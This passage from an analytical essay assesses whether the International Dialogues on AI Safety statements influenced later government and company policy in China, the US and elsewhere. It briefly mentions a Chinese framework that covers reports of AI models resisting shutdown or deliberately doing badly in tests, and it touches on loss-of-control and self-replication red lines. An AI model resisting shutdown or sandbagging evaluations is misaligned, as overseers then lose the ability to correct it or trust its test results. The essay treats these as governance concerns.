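The framing fits the other demands less well. A country that delays a profitable model bears the cost alone, and its rival may take the customers. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them can help a competitor. Guest and colleagues warned that employers may keep people away from dialogues for fear of leaks. The framing made it easier to start talking about safety, but it can't have settled how strict the rules should be.

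It is hard to tell how much each of these explanations contributed. The failure of the officials' talks in Switzerland doesn't show which mattered most, because the officials differed from the scientists in who they were, whom they represented and what they discussed. Unofficial status and the choice of participants were probably necessary, but neither is enough to produce a detailed text. To write one, the participants seem to have relied on existing proposals and postponed the hardest parts.

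### What a chosen group can show

Organisers who choose the participants can obtain a consensus on almost anything. If only 5 per cent of a field of 10,000 researchers favoured binding international rules, those 500 people could still fill 15 meetings the size of the one in Shanghai without anybody attending twice. All 15 meetings could end in a unanimous statement, although 95 per cent of the field disagreed. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the signatures about what most AI researchers think. The signatories' fame doesn't settle the question either, since LeCun is also famous and dissents.

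The signers invite this objection when they write in the Venice preamble that "experts agree" on the arrival of AI that surpasses human intelligence. A meeting of 31 signers, five of whom work for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI, can't establish that experts in general agree. The Beijing signers were more careful and presented their red lines as something "we propose".

The objection is at least as strong for governments. No signer could commit a ministry, and the Chinese signers' good connections don't show how the leadership would decide if a rule cost Chinese companies money. Those connections could even mislead foreigners, who may mistake a well-informed professor's hopes for official policy.

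Four statements with senior Chinese signers make it hard to maintain that Chinese experts see talk of losing control over AI as a Western obsession or a trick to slow China down, as a sceptic could have argued before Oxford. Even if the signers were carefully chosen and represent no one else, the texts show that informed people on both sides can accept the same specific rules, at least on paper.

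Guest and colleagues add a practical reason for publishing such an agreement. Each country may neglect safety because it assumes that the other will do the same. Suppose a government values the outcome at 3 if both countries adopt strict rules and at 1 if neither does. If only one does, that country gets 0 and the other gets 2. A government that thinks its rival will adopt the rules with probability q does better by adopting them when

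3q > 2q + (1 − q), so q > 1/2

With these invented numbers, two governments that would both prefer joint rules can still end up without them, because each puts q at 40 per cent. News that respected experts in the other country want the rules could raise q, but the outcome would change only if q rose above 50 per cent, and a statement by professors may add only a few points. If a country gains more from breaking the rules alone than from joint restraint, trust in the other side's good intentions doesn't help, and the governments need verification.

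The reply also depends on the Chinese signers meaning what they signed. Private minutes would help show that, as would actions that require some sacrifice from the signers. Zeng's attempt to develop a better list of red lines and Pan's tests of self-replication are modest evidence of this kind, since both researched the subject themselves and published results under their own names. Signing a nonbinding text once, at a meeting in one's own city, is much weaker evidence. For the same reason, the eight people who signed three times and the six who signed four times deserve more weight than the number of signers on any single statement.

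## What governments and companies took up

Some of what the signers asked for later appeared in official documents, but this is weak evidence of influence because many other people were recommending similar measures. For example, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition" between countries in January 2025, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on AI. The Oxford signers had used the same phrase in 2023. But Ding spoke in Chinese, so an interpreter probably chose the English words, and nothing else connects his speech with the Oxford signers.

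### A test of influence

To conclude that one of the five texts influenced a later document, four conditions should hold:

- The two share a measure or a phrase, preferably an unusual one.
- The later document came out late enough for its drafters to have used the earlier text.
- There is a known channel between them, such as a shared author or a briefing.
- No other source is likelier.

A claim of influence is "shown" if all four conditions hold, "plausible" if only the last fails, and "unsupported" if any other fails. An unsupported claim could still be true, since private conversations leave no public record.

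Unusual wording matters most. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance, before anyone compares the wording, that a document's drafters used an IDAIS statement. A common phrase such as "under human control" might appear in 60 per cent of documents that drew on a statement and in 50 per cent of those that didn't. Finding it barely changes the estimate:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23 per cent

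A rarer phrase might appear in 30 per cent of documents that drew on a statement and in only 0.1 per cent of the others. Finding that phrase is close to proof:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 99 per cent

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the day after the *Science* paper came out, sixteen companies made voluntary promises at the AI summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy the model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. These promises closely resemble the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

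The published paper came too late to have shaped the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies had to approve before the summit. The preprint and the Beijing statement came early enough, and the Beijing statement could have influenced the commitments through Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. He signed its red lines ten weeks before Zhipu became the only Chinese company to join the commitments at the summit.

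The companies' own policies are a more likely source of the wording. According to the UK government, companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and Anthropic had published one in September 2023, before both the preprint and the Oxford meeting. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that the published paper influenced the wording, though the two earlier texts plausibly could have. The Beijing statement may have had more effect on Zhipu's decision to join than on the wording.

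The commitments leave the main decisions to the companies. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has passed them. A company may also change its approach if it explains why in public. This applies even to the promise not to deploy, so Anthropic could argue that it kept to the Seoul text when, in 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause. Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

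In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, cited the five Beijing red lines to the ministers and asked for tests that warn when a system approaches one, with an agreed response if it crosses a threshold. His speech, which Concordia AI published, is the clearest record of an IDAIS text reaching ministers outside China. Governments usually settle such agreements before ministers meet, so the speech probably didn't change this one. The Beijing statement could plausibly have influenced the agreement if the ministers' advisers had read it earlier, but they could also have taken the idea of thresholds from the companies.

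### The network of AI safety institutes

Also in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union announced that they wanted an international network "to accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The Beijing signers had called for "a stronger global technical network to accelerate AI safety R&D" (IDAIS). Kwok-Yan Lam, who leads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing statement, and Singapore joined the network.

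The claim that the Beijing statement influenced the governments' proposal is unsupported. Both use the words "network" and "accelerate", but these words are common, and the proposals differ. The Beijing signers had in mind visiting researchers and scientific conferences, whereas the governments wanted to connect public bodies that test AI models. Britain and the United States had announced the first such bodies in November 2023, and once several countries had one, it made sense to connect them.

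The network also left out China, although cooperation between China and the West was the purpose of the dialogues. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco that November with ten members and four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of more countries. The priorities did not include monitoring safety incidents, which the Seoul announcement had mentioned, or the emergency plans that the Venice signers had proposed two months earlier.

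Governments may have influenced the scientists, rather than the reverse. Several had already set up AI safety institutes when the participants in Venice discussed such institutes on their first day.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presented its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and Chinese-language documents. The paper has some ties to the dialogues, because Guest and Heide had written the handbook on safety dialogues, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment,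 which published the paper, signed the Venice statement.

Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among the association's leading figures. Fu Ying is not listed on its website, but she presented the association to the foreign press. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's institute in Shanghai hosted the launch, where the association circulated a document with six proposals. One sentence in the document closely follows the Beijing statement.

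| Beijing statement | Launch document in English | Launch document in Chinese, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Governments have "visibility into the most advanced AI in their borders" | The international community "keeps abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems" | The international community fully understands the most advanced AI systems that may exist |
| They have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | It is "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" | It has the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models |

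The Chinese version is even closer to the Beijing wording than the English version is, because it keeps "distribution". Two independent drafters are unlikely to combine the same two ideas in the same order and end with the same odd phrase. Together with the shared signers and the eleven-month gap, this shows that the Beijing wording influenced the sentence.

The signers in Beijing wanted registration to give governments this knowledge and these means of control. The six proposals extend both to the whole international community but leave out registration. Their English version also calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity, while the Chinese version asks only for early warning of such systems.

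It is plausible but not established that the statements influenced the association's creation. Chinese experts wanted an AI safety institute largely because Britain and the United States each had one. In June 2024, Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, spoke on a panel in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups then set up institutes and websites in Beijing and Shanghai, until the association brought the main institutions together.

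According to Singer and colleagues, the association mainly represents China abroad. In mid-2025, they found no dedicated staff or budget for it, and it did not test models itself. The British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The association's name depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 an official of China's economic planning agency confirmed for the first time that the association had government support.

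The statements also drew on ideas from Chinese institutions. In July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, several of these institutions published a paper that described AI safety as a global public good. Xue was its lead drafter. The Oxford signers had used the term in 2023, but Xue was not one of them. The Venice signers built their statement around the term, which by then had a Chinese version with respectable backers.

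### Shanghai's risk framework and the action plan

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Five of its seven risk areas correspond to parts of the Beijing list, and the other two, persuasion and collusion, are new. The seven areas don't include power seeking or nuclear weapons, which are on the Beijing list.

The scientists' statements could plausibly have influenced the Chinese framework, and influence is more likely here than in Seoul because the connection is unusually direct. Tse had recommended the Beijing red lines to ministers a year before Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement (IDAIS). But by then Western companies had frameworks with many of the same headings, and Concordia AI says that the Chinese one resembles them. The framework gives developers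 indicators they can measure, which the Beijing statement lacked, but following it is voluntary.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments, which Singer and colleagues treat as a domestic version of the Seoul text. Five more companies had joined by July 2025. An updated version mentions risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. Two employees of the institute that promotes the commitments signed the Shanghai statement, but only after the first version of the commitments was out, so the claim that IDAIS influenced that version is unsupported.

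The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, one day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so the Shanghai statement can't have influenced it much. The plan shares some proposals with the Venice statement, including emergency response and more money for safety research. It also proposes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. But Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions doesn't include red lines, registration or safety cases.

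The *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is a likelier source for the action plan. China issued it on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Oxford meeting and eleven days before the scientists published anything. According to MIRI, the initiative already supported an international AI institution within the United Nations framework. The claim that the scientists influenced the action plan is unsupported.

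At the same conference, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and it had established the organisation by July 2026. Its stated aims are innovation, narrower gaps between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialist comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to win developing countries over to Chinese technology. The Venice signers wanted an international body with a very different job.

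### Xi Jinping on loss of control

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control", and called for early-warning and emergency response systems (MIRI). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control of AI specifically. In January, he had used the term for new technologies in general.

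Arcesati doubts that Xi meant exactly what AI safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, a "controllable" technology can be one that the party controls politically, that is safe from hackers, or that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. An official could ask for controllable AI out of fear that a chatbot will criticise the party, or that it will copy itself to another server. The day before the speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that described human control more broadly, as keeping people's judgement and power in an age of AI. However, Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati takes as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

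Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a meaningful change in how Chinese leaders talk about safety, which they used to mention briefly near the end of their speeches. Lu thinks the change is partly strategic, because as Chinese models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

Advocates can easily read too much into the speech. In the July version of its memo, MIRI wrote that Xi had warned that AI could escape human control. In the October version, it kept the quotation but dropped this interpretation.

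In September, after the specialists had commented, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published a new AI safety framework. It discusses whether self-improving AI might exceed human control, and covers reports of models that resist shutdown or deliberately do badly in tests (MIRI). At least some Chinese officials therefore use "loss of control" in much the same sense as the scientists, though this doesn't prove that Xi does.

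Several channels could connect the speech with IDAIS. Xue advises China's cabinet, Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and in July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership group. But Chinese officials also had their own sources for these ideas. In 2021, two years before the first dialogue, a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue wrote that AI must always be under human control. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations compared AI to a runaway horse and asked that people keep the ability to press a stop button. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, has also warned of loss of control but signed none of the IDAIS statements. The official summary of that briefing already calls for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, almost the same list as in Xi's speech. It is plausible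 that IDAIS influenced the speech, but Xi's advisers could have written the passage without reading any of the statements.

### Two later declarations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Two months earlier in Shanghai, the IDAIS signers had asked for global, verifiable red lines. Hinton signed both texts, and CHAI, which had co-hosted the Oxford meeting, helped to organise the campaign. The campaign therefore shows that the dialogues had influence, but partly on their own participants. It also brought in people the dialogues had mostly lacked, such as the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security.

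The deadline is the campaign's main addition. It also makes failure visible, and by late November 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026 came from an assembly of more than 200 people, held after an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV and an earlier meeting of Nobel laureates on nuclear war. The declaration's limit on self-improving AI resembles the Beijing red line, but by 2026 companies, officials and many researchers were discussing that danger. The Arms Control Association's report mentions no IDAIS signer, so the claim that IDAIS influenced the declaration is unsupported.

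Its participants also wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, a subject the IDAIS signers had avoided. "Reckless" is as open to dispute as "unduly" is in the red line on power seeking. For example, a government could connect an AI system to its early-warning radar and argue that doing so was not reckless.

### The American reversal

In the United States, policy moved away from the signers' demands in 2025. Within hours of taking office, Trump repealed the order on reporting large training runs. At the AI summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety".

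The director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon after the change of government. In June, the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its functions. The United States had promised the international network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency. The administration put that $3.8 million at risk by largely dismantling the agency.

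Cooperation with China became harder too. The Beijing Academy of AI, co-host of the second dialogue, is now on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. Members of Congress also proposed limits on joint AI research with China. Singer and colleagues expected little American interest in working with the new Chinese association.

The change extended beyond the United States. When France and India announced their own safety institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

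In 2026 the Trump administration partly reversed course, with voluntary tests of new models, the White House accord and the incident channel with China. The timing suggests that it was responding to events rather than to the scientists' statements. Claude Mythos alarmed officials in the spring, when the Venice proposals were already a year and a half old. More than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders added to the pressure in late July by asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development (Arms Control Association).

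### What they kept and what they left out

| Text | Influence | Demands repeated | Demands dropped | Demands sharpened or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | Plausible | Thresholds; no release if safeguards fail | Registration; a regulator's judgement; one third for safety | Companies must explain their thresholds with examples |
| Institute network | Unsupported | Joint research and testing | Chinese participation; emergency plans | Help for countries with little expertise |
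| Chinese association's six proposals | Shown for one sentence | Red lines; curbs on dangerous models; safety research | Registration; proof by developers; one third for safety | Knowledge and levers for the whole international community |
| Shanghai framework | Plausible | Red lines; early warning | Power seeking; a regulator's judgement | Measurable indicators |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Unsupported | Emergency response; safety research | Red lines; registration; safety cases | Mutually recognised tests |
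| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Shown | Verifiable red lines | Registration; safety cases; one third for safety | A deadline |
| Rome Declaration | Unsupported | Limits on self-improvement | Most of the other red lines; proof by developers | A treaty on nuclear command |

Governments and companies mostly took up the demands that required little change. A ministry can endorse more safety research without moving a third of its budget to it, and a company can publish a threshold it sets itself. None of these texts lets a regulator block a model until its developer has proved it safe.

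One explanation is that governments acted for their own reasons and would have written much the same without the scientists. Singer and colleagues think China backed its association mainly to have a place in international talks, while its priority at home remained economic growth. This would also explain why the American government changed direction twice in two years although the scientists' advice barely changed.

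The other explanation is that the statements shaped the agenda slowly, through the people who wrote or endorsed the proposals. Yao, Xue and Fu had already done so, and were then in a position to help when China wanted an institute. Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about safety can spread this way without a treaty, as long as they suit each country's interests. The copied sentence in Paris is good evidence for this, although it is only one sentence in a non-binding document.

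Both explanations can be partly right. A government may decide to act because of a new model or a diplomatic opportunity, and then use whatever proposals its advisers have ready. In that case, the statements would affect what the government does more than whether it acts.

China's next rules could provide better evidence of the scientists' influence. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish (DigiChina). The government's existing concerns would be enough to explain tests that covered only cyberattacks and political content. A compulsory test for self-replication, with a ban on models that fail, would be much harder to explain without the scientists' influence, because they had been asking for one since the Beijing meeting.
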